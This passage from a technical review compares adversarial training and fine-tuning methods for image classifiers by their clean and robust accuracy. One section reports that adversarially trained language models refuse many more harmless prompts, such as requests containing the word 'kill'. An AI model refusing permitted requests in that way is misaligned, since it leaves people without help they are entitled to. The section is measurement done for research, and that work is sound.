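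ARREST's advantage over other methods is smaller. LBGAT, which also uses a standard network as a guide, reached 88.22% clean accuracy and 52.18% under AutoAttack with the same architecture, so ARREST was about two points more accurate on clean images and two points less robust. On CIFAR-100, ARREST was 2.8 points more accurate on clean images (73.05%) and 2.4 points less robust (24.32%). When both networks had additional training images, ARREST did better than robust self-training on both measures, reaching 93.17% clean and 55.73% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 91.62% and 54.81%.

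### The early collapse in CLIP encoders

Fine-tuning matters even more for networks that nobody wants to retrain from scratch, such as CLIP, an image encoder trained on a huge number of web pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and classifies the picture by comparing this embedding with those of phrases such as "This is a photo of a cat". It can therefore handle classes for which it had no labelled examples, but only if its picture embeddings stay aligned with the text embeddings.

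An earlier method, FARE, fine-tunes the encoder without labels. It minimises the largest distance that an attacker can put between the new encoder's embedding $e$ of the attacked picture and the original encoder's embedding $e_0$ of the clean one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|e(x+\delta) - e_0(x)\|_2^2$$

*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) tracked clean accuracy during this training and found that it dropped sharply in the first steps, especially at budgets of 8/255 and 10/255. At the same time, the embeddings of clean images moved away from their original positions, and they moved further at larger budgets. A FARE loss near zero would keep clean embeddings in place, but early in training the loss is far from zero.

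LORE adds a limit on how far each clean embedding may move, relative to its original length:

$$\frac{\|e(x) - e_0(x)\|_2}{\|e_0(x)\|_2} \le \sqrt{\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, a common setting in the experiments, the embedding can move by up to 32% of its length and so turn by at most about 18°. Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that its cosine similarity to any text embedding then changes by at most $2\sqrt{\rho}$, or 0.63, which is a weak guarantee because cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

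To enforce the limit, they use a Lagrangian, as Robey and colleagues did for the clean loss in DALE:

$$\max_{\omega}\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[A(x) + \lambda_\omega(x)\,M(x)\big]$$

Here $A(x)$ is the FARE loss on a picture, and $M(x)$ is the squared distance its clean embedding has moved minus the squared distance allowed, so $M(x)$ is positive when the embedding has moved too far. LORE trains a small second network, $\lambda_\omega$, to choose a weight for each picture, whereas DALE uses a single weight for the whole dataset. After every five updates of the encoder, one update of $\lambda_\omega$ raises the weight on pictures whose embeddings have moved too far and lowers it on the others. Replacing $\lambda_\omega$ with a single number gave similar clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy. Fixing the weight in advance also gave a worse trade-off curve.

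Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP encoder on ImageNet at six budgets and tested it on 13 other datasets. The original encoder averaged 64.0% on clean pictures and 0% under attack. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, with the attacked pictures altered by up to 2/255 using two of AutoAttack's four attacks:

| Training budget | Clean, FARE | Clean, LORE | Attacked, FARE | Attacked, LORE |
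|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| 6/255 | 36.0% | 42.5% | 26.5% | 32.1% |
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 41.2% | 23.8% | 31.9% |
| 10/255 | 28.0% | 41.2% | 22.2% | 30.3% |

LORE did better on both measures at every budget, and its lead in clean accuracy grew from 0.5 to 13.2 points. It still scored 14 points below the original encoder at a budget of 4/255 and nearly 23 points below it at 8/255.

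A limit on the embeddings only rules out some sets of weights, so it can't lower the smallest robust loss that the encoder could in principle reach. LORE's higher robust accuracy therefore suggests that FARE's training ended with poor weights. Khodabandeh and colleagues give the same explanation. If so, part of FARE's drop in clean accuracy comes from an optimisation failure, and raising the budget gradually, as Liu and colleagues did, might also prevent some of that drop.

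The number of updates may also explain part of the gain. LORE updates the encoder five times on each batch, and Khodabandeh and colleagues report that both accuracies rise with the number of updates per batch. They trained FARE for the same number of epochs, so if it made the usual one update per batch, FARE received a fifth as many updates.

Results varied more with other encoders. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, a larger CLIP encoder trained at 8/255 had only 26.5% clean accuracy with FARE but 70.5% with LORE. Another CLIP encoder's clean accuracy fell sharply even with LORE, from 68.4% when trained at 4/255 to 28.2% at 8/255. On the full ImageNet, LORE raised the clean accuracy of the smaller of two DINOv2 encoders, which learned from pictures without captions, from 69.2% to 77.3% at a training budget of 4/255. Its robust accuracy at the same budget barely changed,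 from 30.7% to 30.3%.

### Which layers lose the accuracy

The other approach limits which weights may change. To see where in the network accuracy is lost, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani reset some of the four blocks of layers in a standard ResNet-18 to random weights, then trained those blocks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and kept the rest frozen (*Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, 2024).

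Retraining only the first block lowered both clean and robust accuracy, while retraining later blocks lowered clean accuracy less. Retraining the second and third blocks, with the first and last frozen, gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training of the whole network. The results were similar when retraining started from the blocks' original weights. Gowda and colleagues conclude that the fixed early layers provide features that help the later ones adapt, and that training every layer overwrites useful knowledge.

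But the experiment doesn't separate a block's position from its size. In a ResNet-18, the first block has about 1% of the weights and the last about 75%. Retraining only the first block may fail because it has too few weights to make the whole network robust. Gowda and colleagues also give these results only as bar charts for one network and one dataset. The success of the middle blocks, which together have roughly a quarter of the weights, is still a good reason to doubt that every layer has to change.

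### Choosing weights by their gradients

Gowda and colleagues' method, CURE, makes the choice for individual weights. It gives each weight $w$ a score that combines the gradients of the loss on clean and attacked pictures:

$$\alpha\left\|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w}\right\| + (1-\alpha)\left\|\frac{\partial L(x+\delta)}{\partial w}\right\|$$

In each training step, CURE does three things:

1. It conserves the weights with the lowest scores by leaving them unchanged. These are 30% of the weights in a ResNet-18 and 50% in a WideResNet-34-10.
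2. It updates the others to reduce a loss like that of TRADES with $\beta = 1$.
3. It keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are a slow moving average of the trained weights, and penalises differences between the two copies' predictions. Gowda and colleagues call this revision.

With CURE, the ResNet-18 reached 86.76% clean and 49.69% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.41% and 48.37% for TRADES. On the WideResNet, CURE's clean accuracy was 87.05%, higher than the 85.90% Gowda and colleagues list for plain adversarial training with the best stopping point, but its AutoAttack accuracy was lower, at 52.10% compared with 53.42%.

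It isn't clear how much of this comes from conserving weights. A weight with a small gradient would usually have moved little in that step anyway. CURE also recalculates the scores for every batch, so a weight that it conserves in one step may change in the next, and nothing holds any weight at its original value. The ablation on ResNet-18 gives conservation alone little credit:

| Parts of CURE | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
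|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.41% | 48.37% |
| Weight selection | 81.27% | 49.06% |
| Revision | 83.28% | 47.35% |
| Both | 86.76% | 49.69% |

Weight selection alone lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Adding it to revision raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points, so the two may work well together. But the first row repeats the published TRADES result, and that network may not have started from standard weights. In the full method, conserving 30% of the weights instead of 10% raised clean accuracy from 85.15% to 86.76% but lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 55.65% to 54.92%.

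### Updating fewer than 5% of the weights

In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026), Wang, Ding and Wang go much further. Their method, SAFT, makes a single selection of weights to train and freezes all the others for the rest of training. It first runs one epoch of adversarial training and averages the size of each weight's gradient on attacked pictures. It then selects the 5% of weights in a transformer's main matrices that have the largest averages, or 3.6% to 4.8% of all the transformer's weights.

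In a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting these weights to zero in a fully fine-tuned network reduced accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, whereas zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.48%. The top weights also matter for clean accuracy, which fell from 85.04% to 29.82% when they were zeroed.

If adversarial fine-tuning loses accuracy by disturbing weights that robustness doesn't need, SAFT should keep more clean accuracy than full fine-tuning. The results mostly go the other way. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

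| Network and dataset | Training loss | All weights | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | plain | 85.04% / 41.16% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | plain | 83.09% / 40.53% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | plain | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.37% / 33.20% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | plain | 64.14% / 22.58% | 62.60% / 21.80% |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | plain | 58.82% / 14.92% | 54.40% / 14.34% |
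| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 86.24% / 41.38% | 87.00% / 41.04% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | MART | 75.91% / 44.73% | 70.68% / 40.50% |

SAFT had lower clean accuracy than full fine-tuning in six of the seven comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Its robust accuracy was also lower in six, though often only slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy is lower because the frozen weights leave too little flexibility to fit clean images. SAFT usually beat LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, and it needs less memory than full fine-tuning.

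Clean accuracy also rose with the number of trainable weights. On the ViT-B it was 81.51% when 1% of the weights were selected for training, 82.55% with 5% and 85.04% with all of them. The choice of weights mattered far more than their number. Training a random 5% gave 52.32% clean accuracy and 11.92% accuracy under PGD, even though the pretrained network had 96.26% clean accuracy and 95% of its weights stayed fixed.

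The fixed selection may also be out of date for much of training. When Wang and colleagues repeated the selection after ten epochs, only 56% of the selected weights were the same. They didn't test whether updating the selection during training would recover accuracy.

### Language models and needless refusals

In language models, adversarial training mostly reduces helpfulness rather than accuracy on test questions. The attacks are not bound by anything like the 8/255 limit, since an attacker may reword a harmful request or add any characters to it, as long as its intent stays the same. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that the aim differs too, because the model must avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, rather than keep the same answer when the input changes slightly. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski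 (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to respond to attacked requests as it would to the plain ones. The share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked fell from 100% to 14%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%. But the model complied with far fewer of the prompts in XSTest, which are safe but resemble harmful ones, down from 84.0% to 31.2%. It refused 68% of harmless prompts containing words with a second, violent meaning, such as "kill", up from 8%. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where four adversarial training methods lowered XSTest compliance from 66.0% to between 44.4% and 46.4% and changed MMLU accuracy by less than three points.

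### Limiting weights or limiting representations

So far, limiting how representations change has preserved accuracy better than limiting which weights change. Compared with unrestricted fine-tuning, ARREST's limits on representations raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points and LORE's by up to 13, and both also raised robust accuracy. Of the methods that limit which weights change, SAFT usually had lower clean accuracy than unrestricted fine-tuning, and CURE's weight selection raised clean accuracy only when combined with revision, which limits changes in predictions.

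This makes sense because changing a few weights can completely change a network's behaviour. Changes to a few weights in an early layer alter the input to every later layer, even if the later weights are frozen. A limit on representations directly constrains the network's response to clean pictures, but allows any weights that satisfy it.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues found evidence for the same conclusion in language models. They trained only LoRA matrices and added a penalty for changes in the model's predictions on harmless prompts. After one round of training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 75.6% of the XSTest prompts. Without the penalty, it complied with none, even though the original weights were still frozen.

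The comparison is indirect because none of these papers tests both kinds of limit on the same network with the same attack. SAFT changes only which weights are updated, so one could also combine it with ARREST's penalty and test whether this recovers the clean accuracy.

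## Restoring accuracy to a network that is already robust

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a finished robust network and training part of it on clean pictures. The simplest version changes only the last layer, which turns the network's final list of features into a score for each class. Carletti and colleagues gave this layer new random weights, froze the rest of the network and trained the layer on clean pictures for 15 epochs. They tested robust accuracy with 20-step PGD, using the same $\ell_2$ budget as in the original training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they report:

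| Budget | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, retrained | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.34% | 88.78% | 68.30% | 67.16% |
| 1 | 80.14% | 82.53% | 51.44% | 46.77% |
| 2 | 64.43% | 72.23% | 33.38% | 20.36% |
| 3 | 59.25% | 67.69% | 22.85% | 8.71% |
| 4 | 46.54% | 56.48% | 16.26% | 4.87% |

At a budget of 2, the network gained 7.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 13.0 points of robustness. At 0.5, it gained 0.44 points and lost 1.14. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 gained 1.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.4 points of robustness. Across the three datasets, robustness fell in 18 of 19 networks. The exception was a CIFAR-100 network with a budget of 0.5, whose clean and robust accuracy both rose by about half a point.

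The robust network therefore computes features that could make it more accurate, but using them makes the network less robust. The last layer gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot z(x)$, where $z(x)$ is the list of features for a picture $x$. Adversarial training limits how far an attacker can move these scores for the weights $w_c$ that it trains, but not how far the attacker can move $z$ in directions that those weights ignore. Clean training can change the weights to use these directions if they help predict the label.

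In an earlier experiment, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (*Adversarially robust transfer learning*, 2019) divided a robust WideResNet-32-10 into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained them on clean pictures. When they retrained only the final block, accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose slightly on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. Their plots show only robust accuracy, so we can't tell whether the networks that stayed robust gained any clean accuracy.

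Another of their experiments suggests that the frozen features limit clean accuracy. A new last layer reached 68.88% on CIFAR-100 when trained on a robust ImageNet network, compared with 72.84% on a standard network of the same design. The layer on the robust network classified only 88.84% of the clean training pictures correctly, so it might have been too simple. Adding a hidden layer raised training accuracy to 100% but improved test accuracy only when combined with measures against overfitting.

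Shafahi and colleagues also retrained whole networks on clean images. This could destroy robustness, so they added methods from lifelong learning that keep a network from forgetting what it has learned. They report that a robust CIFAR-100 network gained roughly two percentage points of clean accuracy this way and stayed as robust as before.

### Where robust and standard layers fit together

A more drastic change is to replace the last layers with those of a standard network. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, did this by stitching, which joins the front of one trained network to the end of another. They froze both parts and trained only a linear layer between them:

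$$\text{output} = g_{>l}\big(M f_{\le l}(x) + b\big)$$

Here $f_{\le l}$ is the first $l$ blocks of the front network, and $g_{>l}$ is the blocks after the first $l$ in the end network. The matrix $M$ and the constants $b$ convert the front network's channels into the end network's, in the same way at every position in the image.

The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. One standard network had 90.67% clean accuracy, and one robust network had 84.59% clean accuracy and 56.66% robust accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity measured robust accuracy with a faster version of AutoAttack. On five networks, it gave robust accuracies 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the full version did.

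A robust front joined to a standard end stayed robust if the join was near the output, but lost its robustness if the join was earlier. A standard front joined to a robust end also retained some robustness when the linear layer was trained adversarially, but only if the join was very close to the input. Robust and standard networks therefore seem to differ most in their middle layers.

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the last layers are interchangeable because the network has already grouped the pictures by class before those layers. The linear layer then needs to do little more than match ten groups to ten groups. Even the last layers of a network trained on house numbers worked behind a front trained on CIFAR-10. But such a stitched network behaves like its front network, so adding standard last layers to a robust front doesn't give it the standard network's accuracy.

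They also inserted a linear layer into a single robust network and trained it on clean images, with the original weights frozen. Clean accuracy rose almost everywhere they inserted the layer, but robust accuracy fell significantly. When they trained the layer adversarially instead, both accuracies changed only slightly. One linear layer is therefore enough to move a robust network far along the trade-off curve.

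### Fine-tuning the least critical layer

Clean training might do less damage in a layer that matters little for robustness. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, look for such a layer by measuring what they call module robust criticality. For layer $i$ with weights $\theta^{(i)}$, this is the largest increase in robust loss $\mathcal{R}$ from a limited change to that layer alone:

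$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|\Delta^{(i)}\|_2 \,\le\, 0.1\,\|\theta^{(i)}\|_2} \mathcal{R}(\theta + \Delta^{(i)}) - \mathcal{R}(\theta)$$

Their method, robust critical fine-tuning (RiFT), works as follows:

1. Attack the training pictures with ten-step PGD and save the results.
2. For each layer in turn, change the weights to increase the loss on the saved pictures, until the change reaches 10% of the layer's norm or the search has made ten passes.
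3. Choose the layer with the smallest increase in loss and freeze all the others.
4. Train the chosen layer on clean pictures for ten epochs, usually with a learning rate of 0.001.
5. Mix the old and new weights in different proportions, in steps of 0.05. Keep the mix with the highest clean accuracy among those that lose no more than 0.1 points of robust accuracy.

The layers differed in how much changing them reduced robustness. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, changing the least critical layer raised the robust loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The same relative change to a layer near the output raised the loss by 12.94 and eliminated nearly all of the robust accuracy, lowering it by 53.03 points.

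By definition, changing a layer's weights within the 10% limit can't increase the robust loss by more than the layer's criticality. But RiFT's fine-tuning has no such limit, so this doesn't guarantee that it preserves robustness. The search can also underestimate criticality, since it reuses old attacks and may miss the worst change to the weights. In practice, RiFT relies on the final mixing operation to protect robustness.

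The table gives clean accuracy before and after RiFT:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.46% → 83.44% | 57.10% → 58.74% | 49.10% → 50.61% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.23% → 85.41% | 58.67% → 60.88% | 50.96% → 52.54% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 87.41% → 87.89% | 62.35% → 64.56% | 52.78% → 55.31% |

RiFT raised clean accuracy by an average of 1.7 points and changed robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 by between −0.02 and +0.10 points. Zhu and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and report standard deviations below 0.20 points, so most of the clean gains are too large to be variation between runs. The 0.48-point gain for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 is less certain. When they applied RiFT to ResNet-18 networks trained with other methods, the gains ranged from 0.33 points for TRADES on CIFAR-10 to 2.80 points for SCORE on CIFAR-100,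 and four of the eight were below 0.4 points.

Another reason to doubt small gains is that Zhu and colleagues chose the fine-tuned weights by their accuracy on the test pictures, and appear to have chosen the mix in the same way. Picking the best of many similar networks on the test set makes the result look slightly better than it would on new pictures. Robust accuracy also stayed nearly unchanged largely because the selection rule allowed a loss of only ten correct answers on the 10,000 test pictures.

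The reliance on ten-step PGD is a more serious weakness. Zhu and colleagues state that RiFT also works under AutoAttack, but they give no figures. A mix chosen to perform well under PGD could lose more robustness under a stronger attack, much as MART's advantage under PGD disappeared under AutoAttack.

### Whether the choice of layer matters

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned other parts of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which started with 81.46% clean and 53.63% robust accuracy:

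| Fine-tuned part | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Two least critical layers | 83.41% | 52.47% |
| Five least critical layers | 83.70% | 52.35% |

Clean accuracy rose by about two points whichever part they trained. Training the least critical layer kept about one point more robustness than training the others, but the comparison may favour it. Its figures match those of the complete method, which selects a mix that keeps robustness. They can't have used the same rule for the other parts, because those results lost about a point of robustness. A separate plot of the mixes on CIFAR-10 does support choosing the least critical layer. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning the most critical layer could also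 improve both clean and robust accuracy, though the least critical one still gave the highest clean accuracy at unchanged robustness.

Clean training also does much less damage than criticality suggests. The worst change to the most critical layer removed 53 points of robust accuracy, whereas fine-tuning that layer on clean images removed 1.2. Clean training evidently moves the weights in a much less harmful direction than the worst one.

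The last-layer result helps reconcile Carletti and colleagues' findings with those of Shafahi and colleagues. At 8/255, fine-tuning the last layer gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points of robustness. The loss is small, as it was in Carletti and colleagues' tests at their smallest budget, and would be easy to miss in a plot.

Longer clean training can do much more harm. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* reports that when a robust ResNet-18 was pruned and then fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images until it converged, its robustness deteriorated much faster than its clean accuracy.

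The best part of the network to train may also depend on the task. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning pretrained models on six datasets. Accuracy and robustness conflicted throughout, but training only the bias terms gave the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while adapting the attention layers worked better on harder datasets, such as one of bird photographs.

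### Why mixing weights works, and when it fails

Mixing works well in RiFT partly because only one layer changes. The layers before it are frozen, so it receives the same input $z$ with the old and new weights. Mixing the weights is then the same as mixing the layer's outputs:

$$\big((1-\alpha)W_{\text{old}} + \alpha W_{\text{new}}\big)z = (1-\alpha)W_{\text{old}}z + \alpha W_{\text{new}}z$$

If the changed layer is the last one, this is the same as mixing the outputs of two networks. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps the layer's output closer to the original. RiFT usually used a value between 0.6 and 0.9, which kept most of the change.

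When several layers change, the equation no longer holds for the whole network. Mixing can still work if the changes are small, because the output then varies almost linearly with the weights, but it can fail completely for networks trained separately. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Swapping the neurons, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. But averaging the original weights with the swapped ones makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

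Researchers measure such failures by the error barrier, which is how much the error rises between two sets of weights. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) measures the error at eleven evenly spaced mixes of the two. It calls a model linearly mode-connected if two training runs from the same random start have a low barrier between them.

Mismatched neurons seem to cause much of the barrier between robust networks. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) reordered the neurons of two robust CIFAR-100 networks so that similar ones corresponded, then trained a curved path between the two sets of weights. The alignment greatly reduced the barrier in robust loss. For two of the network designs, some points on the path were both more accurate and more robust than either original network.

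Joining a robust network to a standard one is harder. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, connected the two sets of weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ by a curve with an adjustable middle point $\theta$:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Zhao and colleagues trained the curve's parameters $\theta$ to keep the clean loss low along the curve. The clean loss had no barrier, but the robust loss did. They interpret this as a geometric form of the conflict between accuracy and robustness. However, their training did not penalize high robust loss, so a path with lower robust loss may exist.

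### Averaging weights during training

Two methods published in 2025 average weights repeatedly during training, which keeps the different sets of weights from drifting far apart. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, use only adversarial training. After each epoch $n$, their method (PIAT) mixes the new weights $\theta_n$ with the previous average and continues training from the result:

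$$\theta'_n = \lambda\,\theta'_{n-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_n, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

The old average's share of the new one rises from 18% after the first epoch to 95% after the 180th. Training can therefore change the network quickly at first but changes it little later on, which should limit robust overfitting.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, extend a method first published in 2023 that also averages in weights trained on clean pictures:

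1. Train one copy of the network on clean pictures and another on attacked ones.
2. After every update, mix the two sets of weights and add a small share of the result (0.1%) to a running average.
3. From epoch 75 onwards, periodically reset both copies to the running average, then let them train separately again.
4. Keep only the running average at the end.

Each copy can use its own learning rate and optimiser. Wang and colleagues chose to share weights every five epochs, because sharing after every epoch gave the copies too little time to specialise and waiting seven epochs slightly hurt the results. They ran these tests on a version with a third copy, trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. In that version, the best schedule gave the copy trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks all the weight for most of training and reduced its share only near the end.

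Both papers tested a WideResNet-32-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, and the baseline is each paper's own plain adversarial training:

| Method | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, averaged | CIFAR-100, baseline | CIFAR-100, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIAT | 86.87% / 47.78% | 85.56% / 48.35% | 59.30% / 23.99% | 60.09% / 29.47% |
| Generalist++ | 87.32% / 46.11% | 91.03% / 52.91% | 57.74% / 25.64% | 66.66% / 26.86% |

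PIAT mainly improves robustness. Liu and colleagues also combined it with four other training methods on CIFAR-10, and each time robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell. With TRADES, clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 points, while robust accuracy rose by 3.35 points. Lowering $\beta$ would probably trade some of that robustness for clean accuracy.

Generalist++ raised both clean and robust accuracy on both datasets, but its baselines could be stronger. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 89.09% clean and 46.07% robust accuracy, against 84.32% and 44.37% for its baseline. Liu and colleagues trained the same architecture with plain adversarial training, stopped at its most robust point, and reached 84.28% and 46.33%. Compared with that network, Generalist++ still makes a large gain of 4.8 points in clean accuracy and loses 0.3 points of robust accuracy.

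Training the copies separately seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues trained a single ResNet-18 on the average of the clean and adversarial losses, it reached 87.34% clean accuracy but only 40.06% robust accuracy. They don't report results for this network with a running average of its weights, so averaging alone may explain part of the difference. The improvement was smaller on ImageNet at 4/255, where a ResNet-50 rose from 64.02% to 65.48% clean accuracy and from 34.96% to 35.88% robust accuracy.

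### How much of the gap closes

Changing a finished network has recovered much less accuracy than Generalist++ has. On CIFAR-10, RiFT raised the WideResNet's accuracy by 0.48 points, about 6% of the gap to a standard network of the same design, which reaches around 95%. On CIFAR-100, it gained 2.2 points, roughly 12% of the 19.0-point gap that Shafahi and colleagues measured for a similar network. Even these gains are provisional until someone measures them with AutoAttack and chooses the mix using images outside the test set.

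Generalist++ closed nearly half of the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10, measured against Shafahi and colleagues' figure of 95.01% for a standard WideResNet-32-10. But it trains on both clean and attacked images from the start, so its result doesn't show that a network that is already robust could recover as much.

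## Using separate weights for clean and attacked inputs

Generalist++ trains separate copies of a network on clean and attacked pictures but then merges their weights. Other methods keep some weights separate, so the finished system can process the two kinds of input differently. Wei and colleagues recommend this because they see fixed weights as the obstacle to being both accurate and robust.

Keeping separate weights creates a problem at test time, because inputs aren't labeled as clean or attacked. If the system has to select the weights itself, an attacker can try to influence the selection.

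### Separate normalisation layers and tokens

AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, duplicates only the batch normalisation layers and shares all other weights. They argue that clean and adversarial pictures have different statistics, so one shared layer estimates both badly. According to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), the original layers process only clean pictures, and the second set processes only adversarial ones, including while the attack generates them.

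AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet by 0.7 points, and larger networks benefited more. But as *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out, AdvProp drops the layers it trained on attacked pictures at test time. The finished network processes every picture with the layers meant for clean ones, so it gains accuracy without becoming robust.

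In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) tried to keep both clean and robust accuracy by training a ResNet-50 on clean and attacked ImageNet images, with an attack budget of 4/255. When clean and attacked images shared all the weights, robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training. With separate batch normalisation layers for each, it was above 34%.

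Separate statistics turned out to be unnecessary, because duplicating only a batch normalisation layer's learned scale and offset for each channel worked just as well. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation, which don't use batch statistics, also lost their robustness with shared scales and offsets and kept it with separate ones. The network seems to need only a few trainable numbers to switch between two modes.

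Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 transformer with one classification token for clean images and another for attacked ones, and shared the other 86 million parameters. A classification token is a learned vector, here of only 768 numbers, that the transformer processes alongside the image patches. With the clean token, the network reached 83.56% clean accuracy, 0.92 points more than after ordinary training. With the adversarial token, it reached 49.87% robust accuracy, close to the result of adversarial training.

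These two figures come from different modes, and a user who can't tell which pictures an attacker has altered has to choose one token for all of them. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore blend the tokens:

$$\phi = \beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}$$

Raising $\beta$ moves the network towards clean accuracy without retraining. Blending works because the two modes share nearly all their weights, whereas blending independently trained standard and robust networks failed. A blend still loses part of each mode's advantage, so it is unlikely to reach 83.56% and 49.87% together. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) applies weight mixing to text classifiers, using adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

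### A network that adjusts its filters

AW-Net, the network that Wei and colleagues built on their argument, decides for itself how to process each picture. A second network, the router, examines the picture and produces a multiplier for every filter in the main network:

$$\omega = \big(\tanh(W\psi) + 1\big)^3$$

Here $\psi$ is the router's description of the picture and $W$ is a learned matrix. The multipliers lie between 0 and 8, so the router can switch a filter off or strengthen it. The router also estimates the probability that the picture is clean, and the main network uses this probability to mix the outputs of two sets of batch normalisation layers.

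Wei and colleagues trained AW-Net and several fixed networks with the same method, which uses a standard network and a robust one as teachers. The table compares AW-Net, which has 26.3 million parameters, with a ResNet-50 that they list at 22.6 million. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | AW-Net |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.22% / 44.70% | 93.08% / 44.56% |
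| CIFAR-100 | 69.59% / 20.03% | 73.98% / 17.48% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 61.08% / 10.29% | 63.32% / 8.61% |

AW-Net gained 2.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of robustness, but it lost about two points of robustness on the harder datasets.

The adjustable filters may not account for the improvement. Wei and colleagues score each network by the average of its clean and robust accuracy. Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 70.48%, and adding only the filter multipliers lowered this to 68.03%. The score rose to 72.73% once the router also mixed the two sets of normalisation layers. They didn't test the mixed normalisation layers without the multipliers, so the gain could come mostly from mixing those layers, which is close to what AdvProp does.

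They also built a simpler system, in which a detector sends each picture to either a standard network or a robust one. It reached 93.30% accuracy on clean pictures and 50.11% under PGD attack, while AW-Net, at a similar size, reached 93.08% and 52.37%.

The router distinguished clean from attacked pictures almost perfectly, but an attacker can target the router too. Wei and colleagues tested this by using PGD to maximise AW-Net's whole training loss, including the router's part. Robust accuracy rose from 52.37% to 54.07%. An attack that exploits a weakness in the router should lower robust accuracy, so this one probably had the wrong objective. A better attack would push the router towards "clean" while pushing the main network towards a wrong class.

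A single-step attack left AW-Net with 77.38% accuracy and a fixed WideResNet-34-8 with 62.23%, yet the two were almost equal under 20-step PGD. The gradient at the clean image may therefore be of little use for attacking AW-Net. AutoAttack's 44.56% is a better estimate of its robustness than either PGD figure, but AutoAttack isn't designed to target a router.

### A guarantee for mixing two networks

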